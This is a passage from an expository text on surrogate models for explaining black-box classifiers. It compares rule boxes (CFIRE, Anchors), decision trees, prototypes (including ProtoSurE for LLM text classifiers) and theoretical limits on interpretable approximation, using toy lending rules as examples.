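Because the first step uses attributions, their weaknesses carry over to the boxes. Two boxes can describe the exactly-one rule perfectly, but a linear surrogate fitted to all applicants gives income and savings weights of zero. If CFIRE relied on those weights, it would have no basis for limiting either feature. KernelSHAP would work better here because it gives both features non-zero scores.

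The choice of attribution method matters on real data too. For one network that classified iris flowers, the rules based on LIME recognised the setosa species by its petals, while the rules based on Integrated Gradients used only the width of its sepals. Both sets of rules matched the network fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.89 and 0.84. (F1 is a score out of 1 that falls when rules are wrong and when no rule applies.)

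Müller and colleagues tested CFIRE on 700 neural networks, 50 for each of 14 data sets. It produced usable rules for every class for 687 of them. The average F1 ranged from 0.41 on the worst data set to 0.96 on the best, so boxes are a poor match for some of the networks. On home-equity credit data, CFIRE reached 0.86 with about 14 rules, while Anchors, with no limit on the number of rules, reached 0.89 with about 68.

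Because CFIRE treats each class separately, boxes for different classes can overlap. *Improving Compactness and Reducing Ambiguity of CFIRE Rule-Based Explanations* (Müller, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens. On the same credit data, the rules based on KernelSHAP had an F1 of 0.87, but 79% of test cases satisfied rules for both outcomes. With LIME, 30% did. CFIRE settles these cases by following the rule that was most accurate on the training samples.

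When a surrogate resolves conflicts between rules by following the more accurate one, an applicant who satisfies an approval rule may still be refused because a more accurate refusal rule also applies to her. The approval rule is therefore not a sufficient condition for approval by the surrogate, let alone by the black box. To be sure that the surrogate would approve her, she would also have to check that no more accurate refusal rule applies.

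Removing rules that rarely decide a case cut the number of rules by 31% to 45% and the ambiguity by 32% to 47% on average, depending on the attribution method, with almost no change in F1 on test data. On one data set, though, 30% to 50% of cases stayed ambiguous. Müller, Toborek and colleagues describe a related algorithm, CoBoT, in *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*. It doesn't allow boxes built on the same features to overlap.

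### Bounded and unbounded boxes

CFIRE closes every box at the most extreme values in its samples, while an anchor can leave a side open. For one network that predicted who would give blood, CFIRE's rule for donors required between 1 and 4 months since the last donation and a total donated amount between 1,250 and 8,500. One of the anchors for the same network required at most 4.03 months and an amount above 1,930, with no upper limit. Müller and colleagues argue that a rule learned from samples shouldn't suggest that the model behaves the same way arbitrarily far beyond those samples. That seems fair for neural networks, which can behave unpredictably on inputs unlike their training data.

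But closed boxes can mislead as well. A limit might be where the black box changes its output or just the largest value in the sample. If nobody in the sample has an income above 0.95, a closed box under the sum rule would stop there, and a reader might conclude that earning more puts the loan at risk. Here the open-ended rule would be correct. The maximal boxes of Dandl and colleagues avoid this in principle, because each side stops either where the output changes or at the end of the feature's range. For other boxes, it would help to label which kind of limit each one is.

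### The cost of a diagonal boundary

Boxes work well when a black-box model has sharp thresholds. One box covers everyone approved by the "both" rule, which requires high income and high savings. The "exactly-one" rule takes two boxes, one for high income with low savings and one for low income with high savings. The "sum" rule has a diagonal line as its boundary, so it is the easiest of the three for a linear surrogate but the hardest for boxes.

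Suppose the boxes must never approve anyone whom the sum rule refuses. Each box should then extend up to the corner where income and savings are both 1, and its opposite corner should lie on the diagonal. Together, *k* boxes form a staircase, which leaves *k* + 1 triangles of approved applicants uncovered. The widths of the triangles add up to 1, and a triangle of width *w* has an area of *w*²/2. The total uncovered area is smallest when all the widths are equal, at 1/(*k* + 1) each, which gives

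(*k* + 1) × ½ × 1/(*k* + 1)² = 1/(2(*k* + 1)).

Approved applicants take up half the square, so the *k* boxes cover *k*/(*k* + 1) of them. One box covers half of them, 9 boxes cover 90%, and 99 boxes cover 99%.

Allowing mistakes in both directions reduces the error somewhat. The best staircase with *k* boxes then crosses back and forth over the diagonal and disagrees with the sum rule on 1/(4*k* + 2) of all applicants. With one box that is 1/6, compared with 1/4 when wrongful approvals are forbidden, and with nine boxes it is 1/38, compared with 1/20.

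Even a very accurate staircase explains the sum rule poorly, because no single box expresses that extra income makes up for missing savings. To see the trade-off, a reader would have to compare many boxes and notice that the savings limit falls as the income limit rises. Boxes also hide gradual effects, since nothing within a box shows how much each feature contributed to the score. Someone at (0.5, 0.5) would lose the loan if either figure dropped at all, but they get the same explanation as someone at (1, 1).

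### Why leaving a box may change nothing

The best single box for the sum rule is the one where both features are at least 0.5. If the savings of the applicant at (0.8, 0.6) fell to 0.45, she would be outside this box, but the sum rule would still approve her because her total would be 1.25. The same box describes the both rule exactly, and that rule would reject her. She therefore can't tell from the box whether she would still get the loan if her savings fell.

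This is because a box gives conditions that are enough for an output, and other conditions may be enough too. Under the sum rule, "income at least 0.8 and savings at least 0.2" is another maximal box that includes her, and so is "income at least 0.4 and savings at least 0.6". Both lower limits on savings are correct. With an income of 0.8 she needs savings of only 0.2, but a reader who saw only the second box might think she needs 0.6.

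To find a counterfactual, she would also need boxes for refusals, so that she could look for the nearest one. But CFIRE's boxes don't have to fill the space, so she might end up somewhere no rule covers.

### What a decision tree adds

A decision tree applies its tests in a fixed order, and each case follows one path to one leaf, so there are no gaps or overlaps between classes. A change that moves a case out of its leaf puts it in another leaf with a known output, so a user can check whether the change would alter the surrogate's decision. The leaves are still boxes, so for a diagonal boundary a tree needs at least as many approving leaves as a rule set needs boxes.

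The fixed order also puts unnecessary conditions into explanations. A tree for the both rule might test income first, refuse anyone below 0.5, and then test savings. Someone with an income of 0.8 and savings of 0.1 gets the path "income at least 0.5, savings below 0.5, refuse". The income condition is unnecessary because the both rule refuses everyone with savings that low. A reader might even think the high income contributed to the refusal.

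If the tree tests savings first, people with high savings and low income get a path with an unnecessary test instead. Either way, this affects a quarter of all applicants. Two separate rules, "refuse if income is below 0.5" and "refuse if savings are below 0.5", avoid the problem. They can overlap without conflict because both lead to refusal. A tree can't use them side by side because its regions can't overlap.

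The more features a decision tree uses, the more redundant conditions its explanations can contain. If a bank refuses anyone with at least one of *n* figures below 0.5, a tree has to test the figures one after another. Someone who fails only the last test gets a path with *n* conditions, although that one failure is enough to explain the refusal. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* cites results showing that trees and other supposedly interpretable models can give arbitrarily redundant explanations, and concludes that these models need formal explanation methods too.

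A leaf can also understate how much an input could change without affecting the output. Dandl and colleagues note that the true box around an input, within which the tree's output stays the same, can be larger than the leaf containing that input. In the example above, the leaf requires an income of at least 0.5, but the refusal would stand at any income.

### Several classes at once

*LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) fits a single regression tree to the black box's probabilities for several classes, so each leaf contains an estimate for every one of them. The inputs are versions of an image with some patches hidden, as in LIME. But LIME fits a separate linear model for each class, and the user has to work out how the models relate.

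When all but one patch of the Eskimo dog photograph was blacked out, the network's top two predictions were "Siberian husky" at 59% and "chihuahua" at 17%. A linear surrogate for "Eskimo dog" would include neither number. A tree fitted to all three classes can show in a single leaf that the network still predicted a dog, but of a different breed.

Trees can also represent patches that carry some of the same information. LIME gave the two most important patches weights of 0.4 and 0.3. But with every other patch painted in its average colour, revealing the second patch after the first raised the probability only from 77% to 81%. A tree can give the second patch a smaller effect when the first is already visible, which a linear model can't do.

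Sokol and Flach list six kinds of explanation that a tree can provide: a diagram of the tree, feature importance, the conditions on a path, training examples from the same leaf, answers to what-if questions, and counterfactuals. These should be consistent with each other because they all come from the same surrogate, whereas explanations from different methods may conflict. The estimates in a leaf may not add up to 1, so users shouldn't treat them as probabilities.

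They also state that a shallow tree can match the black box perfectly under certain conditions. Perfect fidelity is at least possible here, because an image with 11 patches has only 2¹¹ = 2,048 versions, and a tree with at most 2,048 leaves can store the correct output for each.

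## What can prototypes explain?

One explanation Sokol and Flach get from a tree is a list of training examples in the same leaf as the input. A prototype surrogate relies on examples like these for every prediction. To build one, a designer chooses a few stored cases as prototypes, records the black box's output for each, and chooses a distance, which measures how unlike two cases are. The surrogate gives a new input the output of its nearest prototype, or the majority output among its *k* nearest. The explanation is the nearest case, for example "you resemble this customer, whom the bank also approved."

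### The lending rules as stored cases

Two prototypes, an approved applicant at (0.75, 0.75) and a refused one at (0.25, 0.25), reproduce the sum rule exactly. The points equally far from both form the line where income plus savings equals 1, which is the rule's boundary. The both rule takes three prototypes, with approval at (0.75, 0.75) and refusals at (0.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 0.25). The exactly-one rule takes four, one in the middle of each quarter of the square. So a few prototypes can match both a diagonal, which boxes only approximate, and a corner, which a straight line can't match.

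The applicant at (0.8, 0.6) gets a useful comparison under the both rule. Her nearest refused prototype, (0.75, 0.25), has about the same income as her but much lower savings, which correctly suggests that a smaller drop in savings than in income would get her refused. Under the sum rule, the only refused prototype has lower income and lower savings. She can't tell from it whether a drop in just one would get her refused, or how much of one makes up for the other.

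Prototypes can also show whether a case is typical. Under the sum rule, she is 0.16 from the approved prototype and 0.65 from the refused one. The rule also approves someone less typical, at (0.95, 0.1), who is 0.68 from the approved prototype and 0.72 from the refused one. His nearest prototype is a customer with over seven times his savings. A prototype doesn't show the boundary of the region it represents, so a user who sees only the nearest one doesn't know how far the likeness extends.

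### The effect of the distance

Suppose the designer multiplies the savings scale by ten and keeps the same two customers as prototypes for the sum rule. On the old scale, an applicant at (0.8, 0.3) was 0.45 from the approved prototype and 0.55 from the refused one, so the surrogate approved him. On the new scale, the distances are 4.50 and 0.74, so the surrogate refuses him. Differences in savings now far outweigh differences in income. The surrogate disagrees with the sum rule on about a quarter of all applicants, but a user would still see the same two customers as the explanation.

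A designer could repair the surrogate by moving the prototypes. With the stretched distance, an approved case at (0.75, 0.5025) and a refused one at (0.25, 0.4975), in the original units, reproduce the sum rule exactly. But the two cases have almost the same savings, so a reader would probably conclude that only income matters. The distance is therefore part of the hypothesis class, and showing the prototypes without it can mislead readers.

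The three prototypes for the "both" rule don't have this problem. Each refused prototype differs from the approved one in only one feature, so rescaling either feature doesn't move the boundary.

### Taking the distance from a tree ensemble

One way to avoid arbitrary scales is to take the distance from the black box. Tan, Soloviev and colleagues (2020), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, do this for random forests and for boosted trees, which are trees trained in sequence to correct each other's errors. For a random forest, the distance between two cases is

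*d*(*s*, *s*′) = 1 − (share of trees in which *s* and *s*′ land in the same leaf).

If two applicants share a leaf in 800 of 1,000 trees, their distance is 0.2. Multiplying every applicant's savings by ten doesn't change the distance, because the thresholds in the trees scale with the savings. If no tree uses postcodes, a difference in postcode doesn't affect the distance. Boosted trees contribute unequally to the prediction, so Tan and colleagues give more weight to the trees that contribute more.

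They then look for *k* training cases that minimise the total distance from every case to the nearest prototype of its own class. This problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time, so they use a greedy search:

1. Start with one imaginary prototype per class, at the maximum distance of 1 from every case.
2. Calculate how much each training case would reduce the total distance if it became a prototype.
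3. Add the case with the largest reduction.
4. Repeat until there are *k* prototypes.

The search can pick from any class at each step, so a class with more varied members gets more prototypes. It is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the largest possible reduction from the starting total.

The forest distance makes the surrogate less sensitive to the designer's choices, but it is harder to understand. Anyone can check which of two customers has the closer income, but a user would have to run both through a thousand trees to check which is closer under the forest distance.

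### Typical cases and borderline cases

Whether a prototype is a typical case depends on how the designer selects it. Tan and colleagues also tried adding whichever case most improved the accuracy of the nearest-prototype classifier. In an earlier version of the paper, Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016) tested this method on telling handwritten 4s from 9s. With the forest distance, the method needed 18 prototypes to match the forest's balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) of 0.97. With straight-line distance, it chose 65 prototypes and reached 0.90.

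However, the 18 prototypes tended to lie along the border between the two digits, often with a 9 next to a similar-looking 4. The average distance from an image to its nearest prototype was 0.61, compared with 0.23 for prototypes chosen by the search that minimises total distance. In the lending example, too, prototypes at (0.51, 0.51) and (0.49, 0.49) reproduce the sum rule as well as the original pair, but neither looks like an ordinary approved or refused customer.

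High accuracy doesn't make these prototypes a good surrogate either. On data about reoffending, five prototypes had a balanced accuracy of 0.68, while the forest's was 0.56. This 12-point gap means that the prototypes' predictions differ from the forest's on at least 12% of cases, when the classes are weighted equally.

The number of prototypes also varies widely between selection methods. On diabetes data with 461 training patients, one older method kept all 461 as prototypes and had an accuracy of 0.76, while another used only six prototypes and reached 0.75.

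### Sentences as prototypes

Prototypes can also imitate a large language model (LLM) that classifies text. Wei, Fazli and Zhu (2026), in *Making Sense of LLM Decisions*, built a system called ProtoSurE, which works with sentences:

1. Ask the LLM to label a collection of texts. The true labels aren't needed.
2. Split each text into sentences and convert each sentence into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Words that mattered more to the LLM's output, according to a feature-attribution method, get more weight.
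3. Group the sentence vectors into clusters and use the cluster centres as the first prototypes.
4. Measure each sentence's similarity to every prototype, multiply the similarities by learned weights, and add up the results to get a score for each class.
5. Adjust the prototypes and weights to match the LLM's labels. The training objective also encourages each prototype to resemble at least one sentence and discourages prototypes from overlapping.
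6. Describe each prototype to the user by showing the training sentence nearest to it.

In one example, a hotel review contains a sentence about a spotless room. The sentence has a similarity of 0.92 to a "cleanliness" prototype, which has a weight of 0.95 for the positive class, so it adds 0.92 × 0.95 ≈ 0.87 to the positive score. Sentences about staff and breakfast add 0.70 and 0.45.

ProtoSurE is therefore a linear surrogate whose features are similarities to prototypes. Unlike a plain nearest-prototype model, it can show how much each sentence contributed, but it shares a weakness of linear surrogates. *Learning to Explain* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2025), which describes an earlier version, acknowledges that the method ignores sentence order and may miss interactions between sentences. Suppose a review praises the room, the staff and the breakfast, then ends with "None of this was true when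 we stayed." The last sentence can add to the negative score, but it can't reverse the contributions of the others.

The 2025 version gives the surrogate's fidelity for four models and four data sets: film reviews, hotel reviews, encyclopedia entries in four categories, and consumer complaints about four kinds of financial product.

| LLM | Films | Hotels | Encyclopedia | Complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
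| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.5% | 98.4% | 91.0% | 83.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 90.7% | 70.2% | 80.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.6% | 98.6% | 94.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | 98.7% | 87.0% | 84.4% |

The average fidelity is 89.6%, which is good for such a simple model. But on the encyclopedia entries, the surrogate for Llama-3.2-3B gives a different label from the LLM about 30% of the time, and in those cases it explains a decision the LLM didn't make. Llama-3.2-3B has the lowest fidelity on every data set. It is also the only one of the four LLMs that isn't listed as an instruction-tuned version, so its labels may be more erratic.

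Collecting enough training data is fairly easy. Fidelity to Llama-3.1-8B was 96.5% with 128 hotel reviews and 98.4% with 1,024. Leaving out the attribution scores in step 2 lowered average fidelity by less than one percentage point.

A surrogate can predict the right label for the wrong reasons, so Wei and colleagues also removed the sentences that ProtoSurE rated as most important and measured how much the LLM's confidence fell. On hotel reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, ProtoSurE scored 0.141 on this measure, compared with 0.088 for SHAP, the best of the four attribution methods they tested. With GPT-4o-mini, ProtoSurE still scored highest, but its score was only 0.005, so removing the sentences it picked out made almost no difference to that model's confidence.

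Each of ProtoSurE's prototypes is a vector that moves during training, and the sentence shown to the user is only its nearest match, so these prototypes aren't quite stored examples either. Keeping the vectors at their starting positions lowered average fidelity by 1.0 to 1.6 points. Even those starting positions are cluster centres, which are averages that may not correspond to any real sentence.

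In tests with up to 4,000 prototypes, adding more generally improved the faithfulness scores, but nobody could read a list that long. Image classifiers have the same problem. *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020) reports that one earlier classifier used 2,000 prototypes for a set of bird photographs. The paper arranges the prototypes in a decision tree, where each node checks for resemblance to one prototype, so a user has to follow at most nine prototypes to understand a prediction.

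### Whether people judge likeness the same way

Wei and colleagues call ProtoSurE's explanations human-understandable, but they support this with case studies and report no tests with users. One of their examples raises doubts. A sentence adds 0.45 to the positive score because it resembles a prototype about breakfast, yet it complains of only "a few cold pastries" before praising the coffee. Many people would call that a mixed review at best.

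A user who judges similarity differently from the surrogate is in effect applying a different distance measure to the same prototypes. This creates a different surrogate, whose fidelity could be much lower than the published figure. A fair test is to show people the prototypes and ask them to predict the black box's output.

Tan and colleagues ran a test of this kind on a tree ensemble that classified cars by fuel efficiency. People predicted its output better with prototypes than with Shapley values (*p* ≈ 0.035, so a gap this large would be fairly unlikely if the two worked equally well). The result is encouraging, but it comes from one study, and most people already have some idea of which cars are alike. *XAI for Time Series Classification* (2024) cites a study in which examples helped non-experts make correct judgements, but they had significant difficulty with the classifier's mistakes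 in an unfamiliar domain.

### Adding the features that matter

Marking the features that make a prototype relevant can reduce the ambiguity. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that showing the nearest cases isn't enough when each case has hundreds of features. In their example, a nearest-neighbour classifier correctly labels an image as a 4, and the smallest change that would turn the label into a 9 affects 13 of the 784 pixels. Highlighting those pixels shows what separates the two digits for this classifier.

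Sufficient reasons can do the same for the lending rules. Under the "both" rule, the nearest prototype to someone at (0.8, 0.1) is the refused customer at (0.75, 0.25). Marking "savings" on the prototype shows that the similar income is irrelevant, as is the income test in the decision tree's explanation for this person.

A sufficient reason can also reveal a distorted distance. With the original distance for the sum rule, the person at (0.8, 0.3) is approved, and it takes both features to guarantee approval. With the same prototypes but the stretched distance, he is refused, and his savings alone guarantee refusal.

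Counterfactuals are less reliable for this purpose because the distance also determines which change counts as smallest. Raising savings alone by about 0.197 would get this person approved, while no increase in income alone would be enough. But under the stretched distance, his nearest counterfactual raises income and savings by about 0.195 each, so he might conclude that both increases matter equally.

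The distance also affects how hard these explanations are to compute. An algorithm can find a minimal sufficient reason by starting with all the features and going through them one at a time, dropping each feature if those left still guarantee the output. Checking this guarantee can be slow. The table gives Barceló and colleagues' results for a fixed number *k* of voting neighbours. "Fast" means that there is an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and "hard" means that no such algorithm exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

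| Distance | Minimal sufficient reason | Nearest counterfactual | Smallest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line | Fast | Fast | Hard |
| Sum of the differences in each feature | Fast for *k* = 1, hard for *k* ≥ 3 | Hard | Hard |
| Number of yes/no features that differ | Fast for *k* = 1, hard for *k* ≥ 3 | Hard | Hard |

The first and last columns differ because a minimal reason isn't always the smallest one. One of their examples, put in lending terms, is a bank that approves only people who have a job and either savings or a guarantor. Someone with none of these has two minimal reasons for refusal: having no job, and having neither savings nor a guarantor. Dropping features one at a time could lead to either.

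"Hard" describes the worst case, and practical problems can be easier. For *k* = 1, Barceló and colleagues used general-purpose solvers to compute even the hard explanations in under two minutes on data sets with hundreds of features and thousands of stored cases. Their results don't cover the forest distance, which depends on the trees' structure as well as the feature values.

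## When can a small surrogate of a given class match the black box?

Two prototypes reproduce the sum rule exactly, but *k* boxes that never approve anyone wrongly can cover at most *k*/(*k* + 1) of its approvals. The both rule needs just one box. Whether a small surrogate can match a black box therefore depends on both the black box and the surrogate's class. In *A Theory of Interpretable Approximations*, Bressan, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2024) work out which combinations allow a match.

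The surrogates are decision trees. The designer chooses a class *H* of simple yes/no tests that the trees may use, such as "is income at least *t*?" for any number *t*. The measure of complexity is the tree's depth, the largest number of tests on any path. *Interpretable DNFs* (2025) points out that every output of a tree of depth *k* has a sufficient reason with at most *k* features, so depth limits the length of an explanation. It limits the size of the whole tree much more loosely, since a tree of depth 20 can have over a million leaves.

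### Approximable and interpretable

A tree's error is the share of inputs on which it disagrees with the black box, under some distribution of inputs. Bressan and colleagues define three properties:

- A black box is approximable by *H* if, for every distribution and every *ε* > 0, some finite tree has an error of at most *ε*. The tree can be as deep as necessary.
- It is interpretable by *H* if there is also a function *f*(*ε*) that limits the depth. The same function has to work for every distribution, at least once *ε* is small enough.
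- It is uniformly interpretable if the limit holds for every distribution and every *ε*, large or small.

"Interpretable" has a narrow meaning here. It concerns only depth, so a black box can qualify even if nobody understands the tests.

The definitions require a good tree for every distribution, which is demanding. A bank's applicants might be spread evenly or nearly all be borderline cases, and there must be a good tree for each population, though not necessarily the same one.

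### Three possibilities

One might expect a whole range of behaviour, with depth growing slowly for some black boxes as the permitted error shrinks and quickly for others. Bressan and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen. If *H* has a finite VC dimension, exactly one of these holds:

- **Not approximable.** For some distribution, no tree gets below a certain error.
- **No depth limit.** Trees of any accuracy exist, but no function of the error limits their depth for all distributions.
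- **Constant depth.** One fixed depth is enough for every distribution and every accuracy.

The VC dimension of *H* is the largest number of inputs that its tests can label in every possible way. For tests of the form "income is at least *t*" and "savings are at least *t*", it is 2. These tests can produce all four yes/no labellings of the applicants (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), but not all eight labellings of any three applicants. If the VC dimension is infinite, the guaranteed depth is no longer constant but grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/*ε*. Bressan and colleagues don't know whether constant depth is always achievable in this case.

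Even when the depth stays constant, greater accuracy may require a different tree. To put one of their examples in lending terms, suppose a bank approves only people with no missed payments, and the permitted tests are "between 1 and *n* missed payments". If the number of missed payments has no upper limit, a single test can get as close to perfect accuracy as needed with a large enough *n*, but no *n* makes it perfect.

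### Why there is nothing in between

The proof starts by requiring only that some tree of a fixed depth *d* be right at least 60% of the time, whatever the distribution.

If no single depth lets trees reach 60% accuracy on every distribution, then for every depth there is a hard distribution on which all trees of that depth fall short. Given any depth limit *f*(*ε*) for trees with error *ε*, we can mix these hard distributions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. For each hard distribution, a tree with a small enough error on the mixture must reach 60% on that distribution. We can choose the distributions so that this requires more depth than *f* allows, so no depth limit works.

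If there is such a depth, the argument uses boosting, which combines many slightly useful classifiers into an accurate one:

1. Take any finite set of inputs. By the minimax theorem from game theory, there is a weighted collection of depth-*d* trees in which, for each input, trees with about 60% of the weight are right.
2. Because the VC dimension is finite, some *r* trees from this collection give the right majority vote on every input in the set. The number *r* doesn't depend on the size of the set.
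3. Join these trees into one by attaching a copy of the second tree to each leaf of the first, then a copy of the third to each new leaf, and so on. Each final leaf gives the majority output. The depth is at most *r* × *d*.
4. If the finite set is a large enough sample of the real inputs, the joined tree's error on the whole distribution is at most *ε*. Greater accuracy takes a larger sample but not a deeper tree.

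The constant may still be too large to be useful. A simpler version of the argument, which doesn't need a finite VC dimension, limits the depth to *d*/(2*γ*²) × ln(1/(2*ε*)), where *γ* is the advantage over guessing and *ε* is the error. With *d* = 2, *γ* = 0.1 and *ε* = 1%, the limit is about 390 levels. Constant depth therefore doesn't guarantee a readable tree, although real trees may be much shallower than this bound.

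### Testing the three lending rules

If the possible inputs can be put in a list, a simple algebraic criterion determines whether a black box is approximable and whether it has constant depth. Incomes and savings can be listed if they are written as decimals with finitely many digits. A black box is approximable if it can be built from the tests in *H* with "and", "or" and "not", possibly in infinitely many steps. It has constant depth if it can be built in finitely many steps from tests in *H* and limits of such tests. For example, "income is above 0.5" is the limit of "income is at least 0.51", "income is at least 0.501" and so on.

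What follows is an inference from Bressan and colleagues' theorem, since they don't discuss the lending rules. Let *H* contain all thresholds on income and all thresholds on savings.

The "both" rule joins two thresholds with "and", so it has constant depth, in this case 2. The "exactly one" rule combines the same two thresholds and also has depth 2, but a linear surrogate fitted to all applicants can't represent it.

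The sum rule is approximable. Anyone with at least as much income and savings as an approved applicant is also approved, so each approved applicant is the corner of a box of approvals, and the rule is the union of these boxes. But there are infinitely many boxes, and a finite combination of thresholds has a boundary made of finitely many horizontal and vertical pieces, which cannot form the rule's diagonal boundary. The sum rule therefore has no depth limit.

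A construction in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) shows how poorly a tree can match a black box. Scaled to fit the lending square, it places groups of four applicants along the line where income plus savings equals 1, with two just above the line and two just below. Each threshold can split at most one group, and every unsplit group remains half approved and half refused. With *n* applicants, a tree with *s* leaves matches the black box on at most a fraction 1/2 + 4*s*/*n* of them. A tree of depth 10 has at most 1,024 leaves, so its fidelity on 409,600 applicants is at most 51%.

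If applicants are spread evenly over the square, a tree of the same depth can match the sum rule on all but 1 in 2,048 of them. It sorts incomes into 512 equal bands and uses one savings threshold in each. High fidelity on ordinary applicants therefore does not guarantee high fidelity on borderline ones.

The designer could also change *H*. If the tree may test "income plus savings is at least *t*", the sum rule takes one test.

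### The effect of a margin

Bressan and colleagues illustrate all three possibilities with a ball, which in two dimensions is a disk. The black box outputs 1 inside a circle of radius 1 and 0 outside it.

The disk isn't approximable if the tree's tests can only compare horizontal positions, because every tree then gives the same output for the disk's centre and a point directly above the disk. Allowing tests that use any straight line makes the disk approximable, since enough lines can trace the circle as closely as necessary. But the tree needs more lines as the inputs become more concentrated around the circle, so no fixed depth is enough for every input distribution.

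If there is a margin, a gap just outside the circle where no inputs fall, the depth becomes constant. Any polygon that encloses the disk and stays within the gap gives a perfect surrogate. An octagon is enough for a gap of width 0.1, and a 23-sided polygon is enough for a gap of 0.01. A tree that tests the sides one after another has a depth of 8 or 23, however the inputs outside the gap are distributed.

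The same is true of the sum rule. If nobody's income and savings add up to between 0.9 and 1.1, a staircase of five boxes fits in the gap and matches the rule for everyone. A tree of depth 4 can represent this staircase. If the gap runs only from 0.99 to 1.01, the staircase needs 50 boxes and the tree needs a depth of 7.

Moshkovitz and colleagues study decision trees that imitate linear classifiers. They scale the features to lie between −1 and 1 and the weights so that their absolute values sum to 1. The margin *γ* is the smallest distance between any input's score and zero. They prove that, for any distribution of inputs, some threshold on a single feature does better than guessing by about *γ*/2.

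The sum rule approves applicants whose income and savings, each scaled from 0 to 1, total more than 1. A random test picks income or savings by coin toss and passes the applicant if that value exceeds a threshold drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Someone whose income and savings total *T* passes with probability *T*/2. If no total lies between 0.9 and 1.1, the random test agrees with the sum rule at least 55% of the time for each applicant. At least one specific test must therefore agree with the rule on at least 55% of applicants.

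Boosting turns this small advantage into a tree with error at most *ε* and size at most 1/*ε*^O(1/*γ*²), regardless of the number of features. But halving the margin quadruples the exponent. On thirteen real data sets, Moshkovitz and colleagues removed the points that prevented a linear split and measured the remaining margins, which ranged from 0.33 down to 0.000002. On census income data, removing 16% of the points left a margin of 0.001, so 1/*γ*² is a million and the guarantee is useless. They measured these margins with true labels, but a surrogate's size depends on the margin around the black box's boundary.

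A gap between inputs with different outputs doesn't guarantee that a small tree can match the black box. One counterexample is a rule that approves people who meet an odd number of *n* yes/no conditions, which for two conditions is the exactly-one rule. Applicants with different outcomes always differ in at least one condition, so there is always a gap. But Moshkovitz and colleagues prove that, when all combinations are equally common, a tree that is right 60% of the time must have size at least 0.1 × 2^*n*. With 20 conditions, that is over 100,000. A tree for the 20-condition rule still has constant depth, since 20 levels are always enough.

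### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest several ways to trade off complexity, fidelity and coverage. The designer might fix the region and the number of weights, then maximize fidelity. Or she might set a minimum fidelity and see how large the region can become before the surrogate gets too complicated.

*Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) describes choosing a surrogate as a trade-off between faithfulness on a set of inputs and a measure of simplicity multiplied by a weight *λ*. The set of inputs determines the coverage.

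The table shows the best fidelity that trees of thresholds can reach on the lending rules. The last column covers applicants whose income and savings are each within 0.2 of the values for the applicant at (0.8, 0.6).

| Black box | Depth 1, everyone | Depth 2, everyone | Depth 1, near her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | 75% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Both rule | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| Exactly-one rule | 50% | 100% | 100% |

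The perfect scores near her cover only 16% of applicants. The local surrogates are more faithful because they have to match the black box on fewer applicants. As with linear surrogates, a good fit in one neighbourhood may not hold in others.

Shrinking the region doesn't always help, either. For someone at (0.5, 0.5) under the sum rule, any square centred on her is a smaller copy of the whole picture. The best tree of depth 1 has a fidelity of 75% in every such square, while a linear surrogate matches the rule perfectly. Shrinking the region makes a smooth boundary look straighter, which helps linear surrogates. It helps thresholds only where the boundary runs parallel to an axis or lies outside the region.

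Poyiadzi and colleagues fitted 500 linear surrogates at each radius they tested, each on a fresh sample of 200 points. As the radius grew, fidelity generally fell and the surrogates varied slightly more from sample to sample. On diabetes data, smaller regions tended to allow higher fidelity with fewer non-zero weights. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend examining a range of radii instead of seeking a single correct one, which seems sensible given how much the weights can change. *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends reporting the neighbourhood together with "coverage", its term for the share of test cases where the local fit is acceptable, not the size of the region.

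### The cost of requiring a readable model

A designer could also skip the black box and train an interpretable model directly on the data. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) analyses how this affects accuracy by treating interpretability as a restriction from a large class of models to a smaller one. The paper splits a trained model's error into approximation error, which is the error of the best model in the class, and estimation error, which is the extra error from choosing a model using limited data.

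Restricting the class to readable models can never lower the approximation error, because the larger class also contains the best readable model. It can reduce the estimation error, though, because a smaller class offers fewer ways to overfit. The upper bound on estimation error is roughly proportional to √(VC dimension / number of examples), so this benefit is greatest when data are scarce. Overall, the restriction can raise or lower accuracy.

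Moshkovitz and colleagues found examples of each outcome when they compared ordinary decision trees with risk scores, which they describe as a special kind of tree. A risk score adds up points for the conditions a case meets.

| Data | Decision tree: tests, accuracy | Risk score: conditions, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Census income | 414, 83% | 6, 81% |
| Car evaluation | 59, 97% | 9, 77% |
| Heart disease | 20, 76% | 10, 82% |

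The heart data cover only 270 patients, so lower estimation error is a plausible reason for the improvement, although the two learning algorithms also differed.

Surrogates gain less from the restriction. If the black box is easy to query, the designer can generate enough labelled examples to make the estimation error very small, but more queries won't reduce the approximation error.

High fidelity also doesn't guarantee that a surrogate predicts better than a readable model trained directly on the data, because a small disagreement with the black box can account for most of the black box's advantage over simpler models. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports surrogates that closely matched a neural network's predictions but missed the improvements that made the network better than simpler models. In several cases, these surrogates predicted the true values less well than linear models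 trained on the data.

### Limits for any class of surrogate

Some recent results don't depend on the choice of surrogate class. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) measures a function's complexity by the length of the shortest program that computes it, and proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the black box must differ from it on some inputs. This follows almost directly from the definition, since an explanation that agreed on every input would compute the same function and so have the same complexity. The result doesn't rule out short explanations of large networks, because a network with a million weights that has learned the sum rule exactly can be explained perfectly in one line.

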